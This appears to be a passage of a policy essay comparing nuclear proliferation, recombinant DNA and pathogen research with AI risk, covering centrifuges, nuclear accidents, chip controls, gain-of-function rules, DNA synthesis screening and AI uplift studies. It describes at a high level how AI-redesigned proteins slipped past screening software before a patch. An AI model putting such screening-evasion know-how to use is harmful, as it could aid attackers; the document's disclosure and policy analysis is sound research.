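*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) provides the best evidence against relying on these controls. It studies the gas centrifuge, a machine that separates the kind of uranium needed for weapons from the rest, and concludes that nearly all states can now build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. A secret centrifuge program is also very hard to detect. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study, Kemp found that 14 countries obtained centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources". In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he explains that he examined 21 programs and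 interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. He found that technology had once been a real barrier but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s. Ordinary manufacturing had become good enough to produce the same basic centrifuge.

This evidence concerns states. It doesn't show whether a terrorist group could build and run an enrichment plant in secret, or how much export controls still delay a program or make it easier to notice. Any nuclear weapon physically requires fissile material, but how scarce that material is depends on how hard it is to make. For a determined government, it has already become a good deal less scarce.

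#### Treaty, alliances and lack of demand

If most industrial states could make the material, something else must have held them back. Asterisk describes a tacit partnership between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit the spread of the bomb. It led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons and the existing nuclear powers promised to move toward disarmament. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think this treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed because the superpowers could by then destroy each other, and both gained from keeping the bomb from other states.

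Kemp's own explanation is that many governments didn't want the bomb enough. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges and went no further. Most states in this position seem content to know that they could build a weapon if they needed one. A bomb would also put at risk their strong economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation. It's hard to separate the treaty's effect from this lack of demand, because a state that doesn't want a weapon loses little by signing.

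#### Failures inside the programs

Some governments badly wanted the bomb but failed to build it. The political scientist Jacques Hymans, whose book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* appeared in 2012, counted seven countries that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and they took about 17 years on average. If access to technology were the main limit, the later programs should have done better, since they had better tools and more published science.

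Hymans blames the delay in later programs on poor management. Rulers of states with weak institutions tend to interfere with their scientists, set impossible deadlines and promote loyal people over competent ones. Kemp partly agrees, saying that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have been limited by their own political and bureaucratic institutions. There is a selection effect, though, because the countries with the strongest science mostly either built the bomb early or decided against it, which left more badly run states in the later group. The later programs also faced tighter export controls, which may explain part of the delay.

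#### How the explanations combine

These explanations are steps in one chain, so their effects multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 40 states has a 20% chance of deciding to build a bomb, a 50% chance of then getting the material, and a 50% chance of running the program competently. Each state then has a 5% chance overall, and the expected number of new nuclear powers is two. If centrifuges made getting the material certain, the expected number would rise to four. Removing a major barrier adds only two states because few want the weapon.

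Now suppose the share wanting a bomb rises to 60%. The expected number of new nuclear powers is then six with the material barrier in place and twelve without it. Supply controls therefore matter most when demand rises, which is also when governments will try hardest to get around them.

Demand for nuclear weapons appears to be rising. SIPRI reports that some world leaders now advocate them as a guarantee against attack. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026, and in May a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Inspectors have been unable to see Iran's enrichment sites since American and Israeli strikes, according to Shapiro's *UN watchdog raises ‘serious proliferation concern’ over Iranian nuclear facilities* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear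 Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026) describes a growing debate in Tehran about building a weapon. It also warns that a pending American agreement with Saudi Arabia drops inspection conditions that Washington wants Iran to accept. The low number of nuclear powers has depended on political arrangements that governments have to maintain, and some of those arrangements are weakening.

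### Whether the skill could be lost

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that the bomb could be partly uninvented. Building one takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. If designers stop working and train no successors, their skill will be lost when they die. Anyone who wanted the bomb later would have to repeat something like the original invention.

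Much of their evidence is historical, and they summarize it in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The Manhattan Project's physicists expected that producing the material would be hard and making the bomb itself would be easy, but the Los Alamos laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the first American design. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support to copy it, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. This was partly because they had to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war. Britain's copy also took longer than the original, even though some British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

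The Nth Country Experiment is consistent with this. Its three newcomers needed only published work, but they produced only a design on paper. In the briefings on the experiment, Frank similarly said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding is much harder to transfer. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a country needs besides fissile material and the will to build a bomb, including chemists, processing plants, specialists in electronics, and institutions that can manage a large construction project.

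MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might be able to build a crude device fairly quickly, and they think South Africa's program did this to some extent. Lost skill would therefore protect better against a modern arsenal than against a single crude bomb. A country starting again would also know that success was possible. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats disarmament as dismantling a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs about what the weapons are for. In his view, losing skills is one part of making disarmament last, and governments would have to bring that loss about deliberately. Biologists face a related question about how much the need for hands-on skill protects against the making of pathogens.

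### Accidents with nuclear weapons

States that already have the bomb might also use it by mistake. That risk is transient only if experience and good management can remove it, and two schools of thought disagree about whether they can.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will fail sooner or later however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. High-reliability theorists, such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where serious accidents were rare despite the danger. They credited leaders who put safety first, backup systems, and constant training and learning from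 mistakes. Perrow's view implies that the risk of a nuclear accident will last as long as the weapons stand ready to fire, while the high-reliability view implies that it should shrink as organizations mature.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the records of American nuclear command. He found a long series of near misses that the public had known little about. The case had looked favorable to the optimists because the military had money, discipline and every reason to be careful, and no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion.

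Several false alarms came during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, fired at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At a linked airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida. A satellite had come over the horizon while they were running a test tape that simulated an attack.

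Perrow's claim about safety devices fits an accident in Greenland better. The United States kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule so that, if communications failed, the crew could tell headquarters whether the base had survived. In January 1968 the bomber on this patrol caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None produced a nuclear explosion. If one had, it might have destroyed the radar, the communications and the bomber meant to report on the base at the same moment, and headquarters could have mistaken this for the start of a Soviet attack.

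Sagan concluded that the records supported Perrow more than the optimists. He also found that the military learned less from its mistakes than high-reliability theory predicts, partly because admitting them threatened careers and reputations. The same incidents can be read more hopefully, since in each one someone or something stopped the chain of events in time. High-reliability researchers have replied that they never claimed accidents were impossible, only that some organizations keep them very rare.

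The absence of a nuclear war since the Soviet test is evidence against a very high risk, but it can't distinguish a small risk from one that most people would find intolerable. If the chance of a nuclear war had been a constant 1% a year, the world would still have had about a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 0.5% a year, that chance would have been about 68%.

The response to the Thule crash supports both sides a little. The United States stopped its routine flights of bombers carrying nuclear weapons, which permanently removed the danger of those flights. But it had continued them after a similar crash in Spain two years earlier, and it eventually stopped because it could not make them safe enough. Other dangers remain, including a mistaken launch. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are still on high alert, mounted on ballistic missiles. Governments can reduce the risk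 of a mistaken launch by taking weapons off alert, so that risk is durable only as long as they choose to keep them ready.

Hatz describes a comparable result for AI. Stafford and colleagues modeled a race between developers and found that investing in safety can increase overall risk if it encourages them to deploy less mature systems sooner.

### The case for treating AI like uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known attempt to apply nuclear policy to AI. They expect capable AI to help terrorists and small hostile states make biological weapons or attack power grids and other infrastructure. They think great powers can deter one another by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. That threat is meant to influence superpowers' intentions. For terrorists, they want to limit the capability itself, and they argue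 that all states, even rivals, have an interest in doing so.

Each of the three measures that Toner criticizes is based on an existing control. Chip tracking, which uses monitored shipments, inventories and chips that can report their location, is based on controls for fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Securing model parameters is based on the protection of other sensitive information, and the safeguards are based on the screening that DNA manufacturers use to refuse orders for known pathogens.

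The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to take such proposals seriously in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, physics turned out differently, and anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with common materials and little skill. Nobody could have been sure this was false before scientists did the research. The treaties and alliances that help explain why so few states have the bomb would offer little protection in such a world, because they restrain governments rather than individuals. If even one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people in a population of eight billion. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be devastated unless states gained far greater powers to watch their own citizens and to act together.

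The thought experiment shows that humanity has avoided nuclear terrorism partly through luck, not just good policy, because nuclear weapons happen to need a material that is hard to make. It doesn't show that AI is an easy nuke. That depends on how much harm AI lets one person do and how well others can defend against it, and the answer may differ between hacking and biology.

Toner imagines a world in which building a bomb takes less and less uranium, which falls between the real world and Bostrom's. She points out that nuclear technology hasn't developed this way, and she is right about the amount of material needed. But Kemp's work suggests that the material did become easier to make, though only for states and over several decades. AI is moving faster. Toner estimates that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip only a couple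 of years later.

### Where chips resemble fissile material

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an article for AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons for three reasons. AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly commercial uses, while the most important use of nuclear technology has been in weapons. AI also has no input that a group of suppliers can withhold from everyone else. Finally, even an old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas the value of an AI model rises gradually with its performance.

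The second reason matters most here because it concerns the bottleneck. Horowitz and Kahn accept that chips are the closest match to fissile material. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most advanced chips using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates chip design. Governments can also count chips because they are physical objects, and a cluster for training the most advanced models may contain hundreds of thousands of them. For a project of that size, the comparison with a uranium plant is reasonable.

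It is less reasonable to expect scarce chips to keep a particular dangerous ability from spreading than to expect them to limit access to frontier AI. The computing power needed for a given ability falls over time, so chips that are too few or too old for frontier AI eventually become sufficient for it. Smugglers have already moved large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to learn to make comparable ones in time.

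The largest difference is that a trained AI model can be copied without repeating the expensive work of training it, whereas every nuclear weapon needs its own fissile material. A country that steals a weapon design still has to enrich uranium or make plutonium, but anyone who copies a model file needs only enough chips to run it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's hope that weapon-building skills might die out also applies poorly to AI, because a model's abilities remain in the file after the people who trained it retire.

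Horowitz and Kahn, however, make nuclear controls look somewhat stronger than they are by contrasting AI with a technology that depends on "finite, geographically concentrated raw materials". If Kemp is right, suppliers can no longer deny most governments the means to enrich uranium, and politics is largely why the bomb has spread slowly. This makes the nuclear precedent more relevant to AI competition between states, which can offer each other security, trade and status in return for restraint, but less relevant to criminals and terrorists, who have signed no treaty and have no alliances to lose.

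Hatz defends the comparison on other grounds, arguing that even a nuclear policy that would fail for AI can teach something if people work out why. The Baruch Plan, for example, shows that rivals will see a proposal as unfair if it locks in one country's lead, whatever its authors intend. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad agreement on AI is likely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like and what each would gain from restraint.

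Toner would keep some of the proposed controls for narrower purposes. Export restrictions can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they can limit how many organizations build the largest clusters. Features built into the chips might also help the United States and China verify an agreement about the most advanced systems. Horowitz and Kahn likewise think export controls give the country imposing them time before competitors catch up, and that the important decision is how to use that time.

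## Recombinant DNA: a feared danger that shrank as knowledge grew

When biologists learned to join genes from different species in the early 1970s, they didn't know whether the results would be dangerous at all, whereas nobody doubted that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city.

Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their main chromosome. A biologist can cut a plasmid open with an enzyme, add a piece of DNA from a frog or a human, and put the altered loop back into a bacterium. The bacterium copies this combined molecule, called recombinant DNA, every time it divides. The foreign DNA usually makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's total, according to Talbot's 1983 history, *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

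The first alarm came in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to object. The worry, as *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) explains, was that SV40 can make human cells in a dish look like tumor cells, and that *E. coli*, the bacterium biologists normally used, belongs to a species that lives in the human gut. Pollack feared "a real disaster" if a virus in laboratory use turned out to cause cancer in people. SV40 had already reached many people through contaminated batches of polio vaccine.

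### A pause, then graded precautions

Berg went on to chair a National Academy of Sciences committee, which published a letter in the journal *Science*. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee feared that the new DNA might spread among people, animals and plants with unpredictable effects. It acknowledged that this was a "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that waiting would delay worthwhile research. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers'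 Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide whether to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, recalls in a report from Michigan Public (2025) that most of them were more excited about the coming research than worried about its dangers. The participants agreed that most experiments should go ahead with suitable precautions. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The safest experiments needed only lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the riskiest needed airlocks, showers and air pressure low enough to keep microbes from drifting out.

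The scientists at Asilomar also proposed biological containment, using bacteria that can hardly survive outside a laboratory. They still wanted to postpone a few experiments, such as those using genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They expected some of their fears to prove exaggerated, so they recommended starting with strict protection and adjusting it as knowledge improved.

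The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research in the United States, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Fredrickson, then the NIH director, preferred guidelines to a law, partly because they were easier to revise. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for Harvard and MIT to halt the higher-risk work while a panel of residents studied it. The panel, which included a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. It recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

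In December 1978, NIH issued a major revision of its guidelines that lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least hazardous ones. It then amended the guidelines about every three months, and by August 1982 it had exempted many more experiments.

### The evidence that changed minds

Studies of the bacterium eased some of the fear. In June 1977, experts meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12, the strain of *E. coli* most laboratories used, is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA can't turn it into a pathogen. Other research found that altered bacteria usually lose out to unaltered ones unless their surroundings favor them, and that genes sometimes move between species in nature too.

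NIH also tested something close to the case that had worried Pollack. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin asked whether bacteria carrying the complete DNA of a tumor virus could infect an animal with that virus. They chose polyoma, which infects mice very easily, so that they would notice even weak transmission. *DOOMSDAY*, a Time article from the height of the controversy, describes a sealed trailer behind barbed wire at NIH where such "worst case" experiments were about to begin. Rowe and Martin's team put the viral DNA into K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice, some by mouth and some by injection. Mice that received bacteria with the viral DNA in a plasmid did not become infected.

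A companion study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), measured how infectious the viral DNA was on its own. Injected DNA was roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times less infectious than whole virus particles. A thousandth of a microgram or less was typically enough to infect a mouse by injection, but mice that swallowed at least a thousand times as much did not become infected. Infection was therefore unlikely even if bacteria released the viral DNA in an animal's gut.

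Critics thought the tests were too easy to pass. A hostile column in Grist, which relies on the historian Susan Wright, quotes from the transcript of a planning meeting. One participant said that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but take the group "in the wrong direction" politically. Another called the discussion "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The column also reports that even the weakened bacteria gave some test animals tumors. The account is secondhand, but the objection to the design is fair, because an experiment with a harmless strain and one mouse virus can't show what would happen with a disease-causing strain or with bacteria that make a toxin.

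The timing also suggests that the experiments were only part of the reason for relaxing the rules. Israel and colleagues published in March 1979, three months after NIH issued its first major revision. Talbot says the scientific support for the changes came only "in part" from risk-assessment experiments. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, traces the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain. She rejects the view that policy simply followed the science, because governments dropped most of the controls while much uncertainty remained and the commercial promise of biotechnology was growing.

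### How the estimate fell while the technique stayed the same

This transient risk was unusual because it faded when biologists revised their estimate of the danger, much as astronomers revised theirs for the asteroid YR4 after further measurement. Nobody had lost a lead, and no new defense had made a dangerous technique safe. Biologists could do more with recombinant DNA in 1983 than in 1974, and far more of them were using it. The spread of the technique even helped, because every laboratory that used it added evidence. By Talbot's account, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones in just over ten years without any demonstrated hazard.

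A calculation with invented figures shows how much such a record can prove. Suppose that in 1974 there seemed to be a 10% chance that the technique was dangerous, in the sense that one experiment in 10,000 would cause noticeable harm. After 50,000 harmless experiments, that chance would be

0.1 × e⁻⁵ / (0.1 × e⁻⁵ + 0.9) ≈ 0.07%.

But if "dangerous" meant one catastrophe in 10 million experiments, the same record would leave the chance at almost 10%. Experience can rule out common harms, but it gives little information about very rare ones. To judge those, biologists needed to understand why harm was unlikely, so the findings about K-12 mattered a great deal. The good record also covered only the experiments that people had done, under the precautions they had taken.

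The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* notes that three decades of this research did not accidentally produce a new epidemic pathogen.

### Experiments that stayed dangerous

In 2001 Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse plagues reported an unwelcome result. A mousepox virus they had altered killed mice that normally resist the disease, including some vaccinated ones. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics asked whether the researchers should have published their findings.

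A larger dispute began in 2011 over H5N1 bird flu, which has killed many of the people known to have caught it but doesn't spread easily between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for people. In December 2011 a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to withhold important details. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both were published that year.

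Supporters of the flu research said it would help people recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines. Opponents feared that an escaped virus might start a pandemic, or that somebody might use the published work to cause one. How easily an outsider could repeat the research depends on laboratory skill, supplies and perhaps AI advice.

Familiarity doesn't remove this kind of danger. In 1974 the harm was a possible side effect, and research could show that it didn't exist. In the flu experiments, scientists were trying to produce a virus that spreads more easily, and repeating the work would only make them surer of the result. A virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people, and better vaccines could reduce the harm. But wider access to the technique would raise the risk, since a single accident or misuse could be enough to cause harm.

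The 1974 letter had already touched on this danger by listing some experiments that would have made bacteria harder to treat or more poisonous. The reassuring evidence mostly concerned putting foreign genes into a harmless strain, and it didn't show that making a pathogen more dangerous was safe.

### American rules in 2026

After the H5N1 dispute, the US government issued policies on risky pathogen research in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. On July 20, 2026, it replaced them all with a stricter one. Under the new policy, federal agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function research" (United States Government, 2026). This means research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct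 one.

The seven outcomes are almost the same as those officials adopted in 2012, when they applied them to only 15 pathogens and toxins. NIH began exempting recombinant DNA experiments within three years of its first guidelines, but 14 years of experience with the 2012 list led instead to wider coverage and a ban. This suggests that officials see a lasting risk, though politics also played a part. The Covid-19 pandemic, and the argument over whether it began in a laboratory, made such research much more controversial.

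A single independent body will review borderline proposals. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The ban doesn't cover privately funded work, and extending it to that work would need new legislation. It also generally doesn't cover purely computational research, even when scientists use software to design new biological agents. Instead, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

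The review body was due by mid-October and the agencies' guidance by mid-November. NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until both were in place. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), says 40 projects have been paused since 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the vague wording could make the policy too loose or too strict in practice. The American Society for Microbiology objects, in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the ban will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

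NIH wants to retire its recombinant DNA guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a policy that would cover all biohazards, including unmodified natural pathogens, and require less paperwork for low-risk research. Genetic modification would still matter, but oversight would depend less on whether a scientist had used a particular technique and more on how dangerous the organism was.

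### Two readings of Asilomar

Many scientists remember Asilomar as a model of precaution. Researchers noticed a possible danger before it had hurt anyone, accepted limits on their own work, and relaxed those limits as the evidence came in. The risk turned out to be small, but nobody could have known that in 1974. The precautions had drawbacks, including what Fredrickson calls "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety" between scientists and the public. But they were easy to reverse, whereas a strict law might have lasted much longer than the fear behind it.

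On a less flattering reading, the scientists raised an alarm over a small risk and left out a larger one. The conference statement is about accidents and doesn't mention deliberate misuse. Airlocks and weakened bacteria protect the public from researchers' mistakes, but not from someone who wants to release a pathogen. At the time, the Soviet Union was starting a secret program to use genetic engineering in biological weapons. A meeting of biologists could hardly have stopped that program, but the omission is still harder to defend than the alarm, since no amount of research on K-12 could have shown that nobody would misuse the technique.

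More than 300 people came to a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, they included policymakers, social scientists and artists as well as biologists. *Fifty years after ‘Asilomar,’ scientists meet again to debate biotech’s modern-day threats* (Cohen, 2025) describes some 75 of them throwing sand into a pit on the beach in a symbolic burial of the 1975 conference. This time the organizers put biological weapons and AI on the program. The Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference* lists AI among the questions arising within biotechnology.

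Opinions of the original Asilomar meeting still differ. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, tells readers who depend on insulin, now made by engineered microbes, to be grateful for both genetic engineering and Asilomar. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the meeting's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves. He thinks this idea protected their independence for a time but eventually "engendered reactive distrust".

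Three months after the anniversary, the White House ordered the new limits on pathogen research. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya presented them as a way for the public to refuse a risk (Reason, 2025). Scientists still have part of their old role, because under the 2026 policy they are the first to judge whether their own proposals are dangerous.

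## Making pathogens: hands-on skill, cheaper tools and AI advice

The researchers who altered H5N1 were specialists with well-equipped laboratories. People who have tried to use disease as a weapon have seldom had such resources, and their attacks have been few and mostly small. The FBI calls the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, the worst biological attack in American history. The bureau concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory, although a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this.

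An attacker needs a motive, a dangerous organism, the skill to work with it and a way to spread it. A larger effort also needs an organization that can keep specialists working together in secret. Cheap DNA and AI advice lower some of these barriers but not others, so the future risk depends on which barriers have kept attacks rare.

### Two programs with money and scientists

The Soviet Union showed that a government can get past all of these barriers. It signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of employees. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

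Even so, the program achieved less than its size suggests. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), blames this largely on poor organization and the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge. That difficulty also slowed the copying of the first atomic bombs, but living organisms add another, because they vary and may behave differently in a new laboratory. The staff of a new Soviet plant in Kazakhstan needed years to get anthrax production working, even with documents and experienced people from older sites. Secrecy also kept scientists in one institute from learning what others had found.

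Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had thousands of members, plenty of money and several trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin and released what it had made several times around Tokyo, but investigators know of no deaths from these attempts. It then used a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, to kill more than 20 people in 1994 and 1995.

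Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned cult members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study of how the cult developed its biological and chemical weapons. They concluded that the group found biological weapons harder to develop, partly because its scientists lacked hands-on experience. The cult's rigid hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the programs but distorted later decisions about them. The researchers were not reassured, and compared terrorists' attempts to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded.

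Both cases suggest that money and published science are not enough. The cases are weaker evidence about the present, because Aum's scientists worked before search engines and could not ask an outside expert about a failed experiment without attracting attention. People can now get answers to such questions from an AI model in private.

Lack of motive is a separate barrier. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, argues that the Biological Weapons Convention has been worthwhile despite the Soviet violation. Only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and a scientist could not openly admit to working on them. Trager concedes that nobody can be sure what would have happened without the treaty. If the norm against these weapons has restrained states, better AI will not directly weaken it, but the norm would do little to deter a cult that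 wants the world to end.

### Viruses built from ordered DNA

An attacker once had to get a virus from nature or from a laboratory's stock. In 2002 Jeronimo Cello, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer of Stony Brook University reported in *Science* that they had made infectious poliovirus from pieces of DNA, working only from its published genetic sequence. The project took about three years and received about $300,000 from the Pentagon's research agency. A year later, a team that included Craig Venter took two weeks to assemble a harmless virus that infects bacteria.

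In 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published a synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is not known to endanger people. They hoped to develop a better vaccine. The horsepox genome is about 28 times as long as the poliovirus genome, but the work reportedly took about six months and cost about $100,000. Divided by genome length, the budgets come to about $40 per genetic letter for poliovirus in 2002 and about 50 cents for horsepox in 2018. The comparison is rough because the two budgets did not cover the same things, but the cost per letter clearly fell.

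How much the skill barrier fell is less clear. A World Health Organization advisory committee noted that the horsepox work had not required exceptional knowledge, much money or much time. Yet Evans had studied this family of viruses for decades. Kathleen Vogel examined the poliovirus experiment for *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) and found that one step depended on skills that the laboratory had built up over years and few people there had mastered. She criticizes intelligence analysts for assuming that anyone with a published method and the right equipment can repeat the result. The syntheses show that experts no longer need a sample of the virus, but provide little evidence of what a beginner could do.

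### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its sequence usually has to buy the DNA, which gives the manufacturer a chance to refuse. Screening software compares each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the material. Many large manufacturers have screened voluntarily since 2009 through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

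Screening DNA orders, which Bernardi and colleagues would call a form of avoidance, is valuable because it doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance. A novice who learns a great deal from an AI model still has to order DNA. But screening protects the public only if nearly all suppliers do it, and people could bypass it by making DNA on laboratory machines unless those machines screen too.

Researchers have already used AI to expose a weakness in screening software. Some AI tools can redesign a protein so that it may still work even though its sequence no longer resembles the original. In *Science* in October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported using such tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern. They ran the variants through four screening programs, which missed many of them. Before publishing, they warned the programs' developers and worked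 with them on a patch. The patched programs caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

The study took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would actually have been harmful. The researchers restricted access to their most sensitive data, and an independent organization now vets requests for it. The patch shows that screening can adapt within months but, like software, it may need another patch for each new design method, which makes screening a permanent job by the stock-or-flow test.

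In the United States, screening of synthetic DNA orders was still largely voluntary in late 2026. A 2024 federal framework covered only purchases made with federal research money, and an executive order of May 2025 called for replacing it. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding rules. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the bill would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers and would test their systems with audits and simulated attacks. According to PolicyRisk, companies would also have to verify customers' identities and could pay penalties of up to $750,000.

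The bill went to a Senate committee, and the American Institute of Physics's tracker, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after its introduction. A second bill would have the government's standards institute develop technical standards for screening. The European Commission proposed its own binding rules in December 2025. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, supports the Cotton–Klobuchar bill and describes screening as a "near-term risk-reduction measure". That seems right, because screening can delay misuse while other defenses improve, but relying on it alone for decades would be unwise.

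### What AI adds on paper

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a tool than without it. Researchers measure it by comparing people who have an AI model with similar people who have only the internet.

Two early studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested models from 2023. In a RAND study published in January 2024, 12 three-person teams spent seven weeks planning a hypothetical biological attack. Experts found no significant difference between the plans of teams with a language model and those of teams without one. The same month, OpenAI reported a trial of its model GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher for biologists with access to GPT-4 and 0.25 points higher for students with access, but neither difference was statistically significant.

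Models soon did much better on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, asks practical questions, many with images, about problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists who could search the internet averaged about 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% and beat 94% of the experts. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a version of the test that the company uses for its own evaluations.

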